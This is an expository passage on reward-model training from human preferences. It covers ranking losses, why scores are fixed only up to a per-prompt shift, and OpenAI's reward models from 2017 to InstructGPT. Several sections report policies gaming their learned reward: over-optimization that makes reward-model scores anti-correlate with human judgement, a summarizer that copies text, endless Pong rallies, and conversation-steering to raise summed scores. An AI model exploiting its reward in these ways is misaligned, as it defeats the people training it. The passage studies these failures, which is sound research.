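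Statisticians call splitting rankings into pairs "rank breaking." Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that using all the pairs still gives consistent estimates, so the fitted scores approach the true ones as rankings accumulate. They explain that the all-pairs method chooses scores for which each item's expected place in the rankings equals its average observed place. The true scores also meet this condition on average, and dependence between the pairs doesn't change that average. The all-pairs loss orders responses like a Borda count because it matches average places.

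The main cost is precision. Han and Xu's formulas for the variance of the estimates show how large it is. For items of equal quality, the table below gives the number of independent comparisons that would be as informative as one ranking:

| Items ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Plackett-Luce | All pairs | Picking only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
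| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

A full ranking of nine responses is thus worth about 11 or 12 independent comparisons, far fewer than the 36 pairs it produces. Ranking is still a good use of an annotator's time, because reading nine responses in separate pairs would yield only four or five comparisons. Picking only the best of four is worth slightly less than two separate comparisons of the same four responses, although the annotator reads only one prompt. These figures assume that people rank nine responses as carefully as they compare two.

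Using all pairs instead of Plackett-Luce increases the standard deviation of the estimates by about 3% with four items and 7% with nine. This fits Han and Xu's simulations, in which the all-pairs method was only slightly less precise. Treating the 36 pairs from nine items as independent is a bigger problem, because it makes the error bars only about half as wide as they should be.

The same formulas suggest that InstructGPT gave long rankings less weight than the most precise estimates would require. A ranking of nine responses should count about three times as much as a ranking of four, but InstructGPT counted them equally. Adding up the pairs without weights would have made the ratio six to one. However, the formulas apply to scores for a fixed set of items, and a reward model also has to generalize to new prompts, which is a reason not to let a few long rankings dominate.

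Zhu and colleagues analyse a case closer to a reward model, in which the score is a linear function of fixed features, as with a linear head on a frozen backbone. They prove that both all pairs and Plackett-Luce converge on the true reward, and that Plackett-Luce is more precise when there is enough data. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, Plackett-Luce had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. Their bound on the Plackett-Luce error grows with the number of responses and their all-pairs bound does not, but they attribute this apparent advantage of all pairs to a loose proof.

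This theory doesn't cover the overfitting that OpenAI encountered, which comes from training a large network repeatedly on the same text. Plackett-Luce avoids that problem as InstructGPT's method does, because it also needs all the scores for a prompt at once. On current evidence, keeping a prompt's responses together probably matters more than which of these two losses is used.

### Which pairs can developers leave out?

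Developers can also keep only some of the pairs, which makes the dataset smaller and repeats each response less often. But choosing pairs by their place in the ranking can distort the scores. Khetan and Oh report a rule from earlier work for avoiding this. If a response in a certain place is paired with any lower-ranked response, it must be paired with all of them, with equal weight for each pair.

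The rule follows from treating a ranking as a series of choices. When an annotator picks a response, it beats every other response still available, and a method that keeps only some of those wins gives a biased picture of the choice. Using all pairs from a complete ranking satisfies the rule. So does pairing the best response with a random one from the rest, because each of the others is equally likely to be selected.

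Pairing the best response with the worst breaks the rule. Suppose many annotators rank A, B and C according to the Plackett-Luce model, and a developer keeps only the top and bottom response from each ranking. A and C take these places in the order A, B, C with probability 0.642, and in the order C, B, A with probability 0.007. In the pairs that remain, A therefore beats C at odds of 90 to 1, although the true odds are 20 to 1. A reward model fitted to these pairs would learn the following gaps:

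| Pair | True score gap | Gap learned from best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.5 | 2.85 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| A over C | 3.0 | 4.50 |

The order is still correct, but the gaps are too wide and no longer equal, which matters for PPO. Keeping only neighbours in the ranking, such as first against second and second against third, makes the gaps too narrow. A and C are adjacent mainly when one of them has done unusually well or badly, and A then beats C at odds of only 7.7 to 1.

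Annotators are less likely to make mistakes when comparing the best response with the worst, because the difference is clearer. Whether that outweighs the distortion depends on how noisy the close comparisons are. The model also learns little from a best-against-worst pair that it already orders correctly. In the example, the push on A was 0.047 for best against worst, compared with an average of 0.115 for best against random.

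Dropping ties can break the rule too. If an annotator ranks A first, D last, and B and C level between them, InstructGPT's method keeps B over D and C over D but drops B against C. A tie at the bottom of the ranking doesn't cause this problem, because the tied responses are not paired with anything below them. Plackett-Luce could handle a tie by adding up the probabilities of all the orders it allows, but five tied responses have 120 possible orders. The computation this requires is one reason researchers use rank breaking for incomplete rankings. Khetan and Oh show that it becomes impractical for some kinds of partial ranking.

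A stricter option is to choose pairs that share no responses, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does to make the comparisons independent. Nine responses give four such pairs, with one left over. The developer must choose the pairs without looking at the ranking. Using only these pairs removes both the dependence and the repetition, but four comparisons are much less informative than the full ranking, which is worth nearly 11 such comparisons even when split into all its pairs.

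### Limiting the number of pairs per prompt

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, used a simpler limit on some of the data for their reward model, UltraRM. For public comparisons from Stanford, they randomly sampled at most five pairs per post, which doesn't favour particular places in the ranking. They filtered OpenAI's summarization data the same way, to stop the model from overfitting to particular prompts. They also kept only Stanford pairs in which one response's score was more than twice the other's, which favours clear differences.

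Their own dataset has four responses to each of 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 scored every response on four qualities, and the researchers averaged these scores to decide which response in each pair was better. Four responses form six pairs, so the prompts could give 383,802 pairs. The dataset has 340,025, or 89% of them. Most of the missing pairs are probably ties, which are common when each average comes from a few whole-number scores.

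UltraRM seems to have processed these pairs separately, since Cui and colleagues describe a batch as 512 pairs and 1,024 responses. After one epoch of training, it still predicted human choices better than the other open reward models in their comparison, averaging 71.0% accuracy on four datasets. This suggests that separate pairs don't always cause serious overfitting. Each response in a group of four appears in only three pairs, compared with eight in a group of nine. But Cui and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements, so UltraRM might have done better with its pairs grouped by prompt.

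### Choosing the best or learning the whole order

Some reward models are still trained with losses that use several responses at once. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang and colleagues trained an image and video reward model with Ziegler and colleagues' softmax loss, extended to any number of responses. They also trained a version with Plackett-Luce on 73,000 examples. The softmax version averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks and the Plackett-Luce version 63.8%, even though Plackett-Luce used more of each ranking.

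Yang and colleagues suggest that learning which response is best works better than learning the complete order. This is plausible if annotators choose the best response carefully but order the rest more or less arbitrarily, because Plackett-Luce also trains on that order. Two of the six benchmarks also favour the softmax loss, since they check only whether the model scores the best of four responses highest.

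The difference is small, though. Changing the activation function in the score head from SiLU to GeLU also lowered the average from 64.8% to 63.8%. Only 35% of the examples in the full training set had more than two responses, and the two losses are identical on the rest. The comparison did not include InstructGPT's all-pairs loss. Its result, like this model's readout results, may not carry over to separate scoring.

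## Why scores are fixed only up to a shift

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Even unlimited training comparisons would determine only these gaps, not how high the scores are. Statisticians would therefore say that the comparisons identify the gaps but not the level of the scores. This limits what developers can safely do with a score.

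### Adding a constant changes no prediction

Take the three responses to one prompt, with scores of 2.0 for A, 0.5 for B and -1.0 for C, and add 7 to each. The scores become 9.0, 7.5 and 6.0, but A is still 1.5 above B, so the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is still 0.82. In terms of strengths, adding 7 multiplies every strength by $e^7$, or about 1,097, and this factor cancels:

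$$\frac{e^{r_A + 7}}{e^{r_A + 7} + e^{r_B + 7}} = \frac{e^7 e^{r_A}}{e^7 (e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The amount doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt *x*, so both scores in a pair receive whatever amount *C*(*x*) belongs to that prompt:

$$[r(x, y_c) + C(x)] - [r(x, y_r) + C(x)] = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

The shifted reward model has exactly the same loss as the original on any dataset of this kind, so collecting more comparisons can't distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons and not an absolute measuring device. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the same result for the Plackett-Luce model of rankings, where the factor $e^{C(x)}$ cancels at every step. InstructGPT's ranking data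 therefore leaves one constant free for each of its roughly 33,000 prompts.

A reward model's scores don't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Suppose a model gives two poems written for the same prompt scores of 7 and 5, and gives two answers to a programming question scores of 2 and -1. Subtracting 4 from both poems' scores gives 3 and 1, which moves the second poem from above the first answer to below it. The model still predicts that people will choose the second poem over the first 12% of the time, and the first answer over the second 95% of the time.

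### The best policy doesn't depend on the shift

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected score minus the KL penalty. Adding *C*(*x*) to the scores changes the expected score for a prompt like this:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,[r(x, y) + C(x)] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x, y) + C(x)$$

The last term equals *C*(*x*) because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the scores, so the shift changes every policy's objective by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

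Rafailov and colleagues reach this result through a formula for the best policy. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy. To derive the formula, divide the objective for one prompt by −β, which turns maximizing into minimizing:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right]$$

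Then define a new distribution by multiplying the fine-tuned model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by their total, *Z*(*x*):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). *Z*(*x*) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π\*, so the best policy is π\*. Adding *C*(*x*) to every score multiplies the numerator and *Z*(*x*) by the same factor, $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, which cancels.

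For example, suppose the fine-tuned model can produce only A, B and C, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and β is 1. The products in the numerator are 1.48, 0.82 and 0.11, and *Z* is 2.41, so the best policy produces A 61% of the time, B 34% and C 5%. Adding 7 to every score raises *Z* to about 2,646 and leaves the percentages unchanged.

Direct preference optimization relies on this freedom. Each family of equivalent reward functions has exactly one member for which *Z*(*x*) is 1 on every prompt. That member's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. In the example, its scores are 1.12 for A, -0.38 for B and -1.88 for C. Rafailov and colleagues can therefore train the policy directly on comparisons, without computing *Z*(*x*).

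The proof covers the best policy but not how easily training finds it. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm samples a response and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. With scores of 9.0, 7.5 and 6.0, it would raise the probability of whichever response it sampled, including C. The effect of the extra 7 averages out over many samples, but in a small batch it adds noise. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this noise can make training unstable. PPO can subtract the common amount using a learned value function, though they note that the value function can also be hard to train.

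The proof also assumes that the policy has no control over its prompts. In a conversation, the prompt for the second reply includes the first reply. If a developer adds up the scores of all the replies, the policy can raise its total by steering the conversation towards prompts with a high *C*(*x*), even if its replies get no better.

### Which uses of a score are safe?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for questions like this. First, find all the reward functions that would fit the data equally well. A use of the reward is safe if every one of those functions leads to the same result. For a reward model trained on comparisons within prompts, this means checking whether the result changes when *C*(*x*) does. The table applies the test to common uses of a score, with 7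 added to A, B and C as the example:

| Use of the score | Safe? | Effect of adding 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several responses to one prompt | Yes | A still wins |
| Find the best policy under a KL penalty | Yes | Same probabilities |
| Deduct 1 point for a fault | Yes | A still loses 1 point |
| Add the raw scores of two reward models | Yes | Every total rises by 7 |
| Accept responses that score above 1 | No | All three pass instead of only A |
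| Keep the highest scores across many prompts | No | A, B and C displace responses to other prompts |
| Take the log-sigmoid of the score before reinforcement learning | No | The gap between A and C falls from 1.19 to 0.002 |
| Add the log-sigmoids of two reward models' scores | No | The order of responses can change |
| Replace the score of an unfinished response with -1 | No | Cutting off A costs 10 points instead of 3 |

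*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to turn scores into probabilities before using them to block unsafe responses or decide which model should handle a request. But a layer whose only input is the score can't remove the prompt shift *C*(*x*), because it gives a score of 5 the same probability on every prompt. At best, its probabilities are right on average over the prompts used to fit it. Removing the shift requires information about the prompt, such as the score of another response to it.

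Filtering a dataset by score has the same problem. If a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses above, both poems stay in the dataset, including the one that people usually reject. Subtracting 4 from both poems' scores changes the top two to the preferred poem and the preferred programming answer. Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt selects those same two responses whatever the shift.

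A nonlinear transform stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so its effect depends on where the scores lie. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point this out for the log-sigmoid, the logarithm of σ applied to a score. It is nearly flat for high scores and nearly a straight line with slope 1 for low ones. If the scores of A, B and C are all 7 higher, the transform removes almost all the difference between them, and if they are all 7 lower, it leaves the gaps almost unchanged. The order stays the same, so the same response is picked as best, but reinforcement learning on the transformed scores would produce a different policy.

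When transformed scores are added together, a shift can change even the order of the responses. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and another scores 0 and 5. The log-sigmoids of these scores add up to -0.25 for the first response and -0.70 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Adding 7 to both helpfulness scores changes the totals to -0.13 and -0.01, so the second ranks higher. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the transform.

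Developers can safely subtract a fixed penalty from the score, because the scores of all responses to a prompt still contain the same shift, *C*(*x*). Replacing the score with a fixed value, such as the reward of -1 for unfinished summaries, is unsafe because a low *C*(*x*) can put the score of every finished response below -1.

### The scale is identified, but only through mistakes

Multiplying the scores by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the predicted probabilities. If the model was calibrated, doubling its scores makes it fit the data worse. So if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the comparisons determine the size of the gaps between scores, measured in log-odds.

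In reinforcement learning, the formula for the best policy contains the score divided by β, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. In the earlier example, doubling the scores would make the best policy produce A 89% of the time instead of 61%.

The information about scale comes from people's inconsistent choices. Skalse and colleagues compare noisy choices, which follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with perfect choices, in which the better option always wins. With unlimited data, noisy choices reveal the size of the differences in reward, whereas perfect choices reveal only the order of the options. If A always beats B, the gap could be 5 or 500. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Most preference datasets contain each pair only once.

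Because the scale comes from noise, it varies with the annotators. If careful annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, the score gap is 2.2. If hurried annotators choose A only 70% of the time, the gap is 0.85, although the responses are the same. Sun and colleagues note that the size of the scores already reflects the amount of noise, so a reward model has no separate parameter for it.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result for annotators whose attention varies from pair to pair. It writes the log-odds of choosing response *i* over response *j* as

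$$\ell_{ij} = a_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + d_{ij}$$

Here *v* is the underlying quality of a response, *a* is how much attention the annotator pays, and *d* is a default tendency to choose one of the two regardless of quality. Log-odds of 1.5 could come from a quality gap of 1.5 with attention of 1, or from a gap of 3 with attention of 0.5. With suitable defaults, any set of qualities can explain the same choices. We can't tell these explanations apart by using a larger network or collecting more data of the same kind. The paper allows attention and defaults to differ freely for every pair. This is probably too pessimistic, but it shows how much the usual interpretation of a gap depends on assuming equal attention.

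Even with perfectly attentive annotators, a large gap between scores reflects how strongly people agree on which response is better, rather than how much better it is. Almost everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, so the gap could be very large even though the mistake is minor. Choices between gambles would measure importance more directly. If scores of 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0 measured the value of responses A, B and C to someone, that person would be indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a fair coin for A or C, because 0.5 is halfway between 2.0 and -1.0. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles identify the relative sizes of the gaps, though not the overall scale, even when the choices contain no noise.

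### How overtraining inflates the scale

A finite training set can be separable, meaning that some setting of the network's weights orders every training pair correctly. Multiplying all the scores from that setting by a number above 1 lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss. If the training data contain only A over B, B over C and A over C, the average loss is 0.150 with the original scores, 0.033 with doubled scores and about 0.0000002 with scores ten times as large.

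Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that single yes-or-no labels could in theory push gaps towards infinity in this way. They argue that neural networks counteract this because they tend to give similar texts similar scores. If people preferred one response to a second but preferred a near-copy of the second to a near-copy of the first, the network could not easily fit both choices with wide gaps. This protection weakens if the network trains long enough to memorize individual pairs. The size of the scores then depends on how long training lasted as well as on people's preferences.

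Their simulations give some evidence that ordinary reward models learn the relative sizes of gaps. The researchers created items with known values and trained small networks on 50 comparisons at a time. With the standard Bradley-Terry loss, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps was clearly above zero. ResponseRank, which also uses how quickly a simulated person chose, reached the same performance with 61% to 83% of the data. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number wouldn't change the correlation, so it doesn't test whether a gap of 1.5 means odds of 4.5 to 1.

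Score gaps from separately trained reward models are hard to compare because the models can differ in scale, so a gap of 2 in one may correspond to a gap of 4 in another. Haque and colleagues report score differences separately for each combination of model and dataset, and use one shared reward model to compare policies. They give the free additive constant as the reason, but that constant cancels in a difference. Their caution is still justified because of the differences in scale.

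### Connected comparison graphs

The classical Bradley-Terry model estimates a separate score for each item, without a network. The comparison graph shows which scores the data identify. It has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. The graph is connected if every item can be reached from every other by following the lines.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a connected comparison graph leaves only one constant free, which can be fixed by requiring, for example, that the scores add up to zero. If the graph has separate groups, each group has its own free constant. Suppose people compare A, B and C with each other, and compare D and E only with each other. Adding 100 to the scores of both D and E changes no prediction for the pairs people compared, so those comparisons can't determine whether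 D is better than A.

Connecting all the items through comparisons guarantees that the scores are identified, but not that a finite estimate exists. An item that has won all its comparisons gets an infinite score. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957 to guarantee a finite estimate. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. A penalty on large scores also guarantees a finite estimate, whatever the results.

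Chatbot Arena easily produces a connected graph because it has few models and many comparisons. Preference data for a reward model have many responses and few comparisons of each. A dataset of 100,000 separate pairs contains 200,000 responses in 100,000 unconnected groups, and connecting them all would take at least 199,999 comparisons in total. Ford's condition fails too, because one response in each pair has never lost. A table of separate scores for each response, fitted to these data, would have an infinite gap in every pair and a free constant for every prompt. Longer rankings make the groups larger but don't connect one prompt to another.

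### What settles the shift in a trained network

This is less of a problem for a reward model, because it computes every score with the same weights and has no separate constant to set for each prompt. But a trained network still returns a definite number, so something must determine *C*(*x*).

Suppose a reward model has a linear head on a frozen backbone, and one entry of the hidden state is 10 for medical prompts and 0 for all others. Both responses to a medical prompt have a 10 in this entry, so it cancels in the score gap and the gradient for its weight is zero. If that weight starts at 0.3, it stays at 0.3, and every response to a medical prompt scores 3 points higher than it would if the weight were zero. Weight decay is often used in training and shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so it would gradually reduce this bonus as a side effect.

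Training the backbone makes the shift harder to predict. The loss pushes the chosen and rejected scores apart by changing weights that the network also uses for other texts, so both scores may rise or both may fall, and scores on unrelated prompts can move as well. *C*(*x*) therefore depends on pretraining, the random initial head, the order of the data and the length of training. Two reward models could agree on every comparison and still have different shifts.

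Scores on different prompts can still be related. If the network has learned to add about 3 points for correctness, it will tend to do so on every prompt, and a correct answer to one question will often outscore a wrong answer to another. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that scores are comparable to the extent that similar training comparisons connect them. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a program. Sensible scores across prompts depend on how the network generalizes, which the loss doesn't measure.

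### Would comparisons across prompts identify the shift?

In principle they would. If annotators also compared a response to one prompt with a response to another, the predicted log-odds would include the difference between the two shifts:

$$[r(x_1, y_1) + C(x_1)] - [r(x_2, y_2) + C(x_2)]$$

When a comparison is between responses to two different prompts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, adding *C*(*x*) to the scores changes the predicted preference probability unless *C*(*x*₁) and *C*(*x*₂) are equal. With enough such comparisons to connect all the prompts, only one constant, shared by every prompt, would remain free. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning in general, where comparing complete sequences of actions from different starting points leaves one constant shared by all the starting points. Their result corresponds to this one if prompts are the starting points and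 responses are the sequences.

They also show that comparing fragments of sequences can remove the last constant. A fragment with no actions has a total reward of zero by definition, so comparing other fragments with it sets the zero point. Responses to a prompt have no obvious equivalent, since people may like or dislike even an empty response.

Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons across prompts in their experiments on picking the best response. A language model wrote two responses to each training prompt. The researchers either compared these two or paired responses at random across prompts. The main experiment used 40,000 comparisons. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better picks.

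Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate labels. Two responses from the same model are often similar in quality, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varied as much between prompts as it does within them, their formula would give 72.5% for pairs from different prompts. Identifying *C*(*x*) can't explain the improvement, because picking the best response to one prompt doesn't depend on *C*(*x*).

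Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers used only the two middle-ranked responses out of ten for each prompt, comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst of the ten, comparisons across prompts lost most of their advantage.

Reward models supplied the labels, so it is less clear whether this would work with people. A reward model can compare any two texts because it gives each a number, but those numbers include any prompt shifts left over from its own training. A person asked whether a good poem is better than a correct program has to decide what the question means. One annotator might consider how well each response does its job, and another might consider which job is harder or more useful. The comparisons would then identify a *C*(*x*) that reflects these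 interpretations, and the network would have to learn differences between prompts that don't affect the best policy. Developers who need a meaningful zero will usually find it simpler to choose one for each prompt, for instance by subtracting the average score of several responses to it.

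## OpenAI's reward models from Atari to InstructGPT

OpenAI, at first together with DeepMind, put the scalar reward model together in four projects over five years. All four trained a network to predict human choices, but the network and the data changed each time:

| Year | Tasks | Human judgements | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari games | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Small networks trained from scratch |
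| 2019 | Continuing stories, summarizing | 5,000 per style, up to 60,000 per summarization task | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters |
| 2020 | Summarizing Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | GPT-3-style models, mainly 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| 2022 | Following instructions | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | GPT-3 with 6 billion |

### Robots and Atari games, 2017

Christiano and colleagues gave every moment of behaviour its own reward. For the robots, their network took one observation and one action and returned a number. People judged whole clips, so the predicted choice depended on the sum of the rewards over each clip:

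$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\left(\sum_t r(o_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t r(o_t^2, a_t^2)\right)$$

Here *o* and *a* are the observation and the action at step *t*, and the superscripts number the clips. An Atari clip lasted 25 steps, so a gap of 1.5 in total reward between two clips could come from one good moment or from an advantage of 0.06 at every step. Nobody labelled single steps, so the network had to learn from many comparisons which moments mattered.

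The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. This changes the predicted probability to

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

The 10% assumption keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so a label that strongly contradicts the prediction has little effect on training, as if it were probably a mistake. Under the standard loss, the gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.95 when a label contradicts a gap of 3, and almost 1 when it contradicts a gap of 6. With the 10% assumption, these values fall to 0.44 and 0.04. The later language projects went back to the formula without this assumption.

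The reward came from an ensemble of three networks. The researchers trained each network on its own random sample of the comparisons, then put the three outputs on a common scale and averaged them. To choose which clips people would compare, software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

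On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. The seven Atari games were harder. With simulated feedback, the system matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human feedback, it failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score, since people rewarded any progress towards passing a car and the score counts only completed passes.

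The method could also teach behaviour that no one had written a reward for. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

One failure that mattered for later work occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then stopped updating the reward network. The policy moved on to behaviour that was not in the network's training data. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

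### The first language models, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text and replaced the small networks with GPT-2. They put a randomly initialized linear head on the model's final hidden state, a design that later reward models kept. The reward model gave each whole response one score instead of a reward at every step.

For "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019), OpenAI first tried to train the reward model and the policy as one network with two outputs, hoping that the reward model would learn from the policy's experience. This failed because the policy trained on two million responses while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the reward model good enough would have taken many passes through those labels, which would have made it overfit. Reward models and policies have usually been separate networks since.

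Two of the four tasks were to continue passages from books, one in a happy style and one in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers picked the best of four responses each time.

Training a policy to write in a given style took very little data. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the trained policy to the original model 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for descriptive ones, and using 20,000 labels did not improve the results. People also preferred the happy policy to one trained with an existing classifier of product reviews in 77% of comparisons. This was early evidence that asking people directly can work better than using an existing measure.

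In summarization, people preferred the summaries of a policy trained with 60,000 labels to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But they preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the policy's summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news. The researchers call the policy a "smart copier" because it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, while skipping greetings and other openings that weren't worth copying.

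Copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 and 29 of the copier's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The researchers had told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and gave no instruction against copying. But that doesn't explain why labellers ranked copied text so far above summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked only for copying, which is much quicker than checking facts.

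So the reward model may have learned its labels quite well, but the labels were wrong. The researchers had reason to suspect the labels. Given four Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same one 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Picking at random would produce 25% agreement.

A code change during the project accidentally reversed the sign of the reward model's score. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training favoured the text the reward model scored lowest while keeping the policy close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon produced only such text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had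 finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers in Toyota's factories can pull to halt the line.

During the main summarization runs, the researchers collected labels continuously and retrained the reward model 19 times. About two thirds of the time, people preferred the resulting policies to ones trained on labels collected beforehand. However, the software was complicated, and bad labellers had often already harmed training before anyone noticed. The researchers recommended collecting labels in large batches instead.

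### Better summaries, 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took that advice and concentrated on label quality. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now compared two summaries at a time and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers also used only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to reduce the effect of length.

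The reward model started from a model fine-tuned to write summaries, with a new linear head added. It was the same size as the policy. It also supplied the starting weights for the value function, a use that became important two years later.

This time the policies did more than copy the source text. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained without human feedback. After a correction for length, they still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Training that policy took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning and thousands of hours of labelling.

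Stiennon and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on its size and the amount of training data. They trained models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The datasets span three doublings, or about 3 points, and the models span a little over six, or about 11 points if the trend held throughout.

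They then tested what the reward models had learned:

| Test | 1.3B model | 6.7B model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with labellers on news summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Prefers a summary after a person has improved it | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers the original to a copy with the people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | not given |
| Prefers an improvement that makes the summary shorter | not given | 62.6% | 76.4% |

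The first row is impressive because the models had trained only on Reddit posts. The third shows that they could detect when an edit reversed who did what to whom, even though nearly all the words stayed the same. The last row shows a bias towards length. When an edit made a summary better and shorter, the larger model missed the improvement much more often than people did.

To see how far a policy can exploit a bias like this, the researchers trained policies on an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the reward model predicted that they were still improving. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. Optimizing ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, failed in the same way, but quality peaked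 sooner and at a lower level, so the learned reward model was the better target.

### InstructGPT, 2022

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to almost anything a customer might ask. Of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, about 26,600 came from customers of OpenAI's API, and contractors wrote the other 6,600. The researchers used at most 200 prompts per customer and put each customer's prompts either all in the training data or all outside it. About 40 contractors ranked the responses, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content.

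OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. It had also tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which could reach a lower loss on new comparisons but was less stable in training. The value function starts from the reward model's weights, so an unstable reward model would have given PPO a poor start. Using 175 billion parameters for both would also have made reinforcement learning require far more compute. In early tests, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably and led to equally good policies.

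The paper gives two accounts of the reward model's starting point. The main text describes a model fine-tuned on contractors' demonstrations. According to the appendix, the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public datasets of questions and reading tests. OpenAI chose this model mostly for historical reasons, and got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or from the model trained on demonstrations.

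The learning rate peaked at 9e-6 and fell to a tenth of that by the end of training. Changing it by up to 50% made little difference. The number of epochs mattered much more, and OpenAI trained for only one to avoid overfitting.

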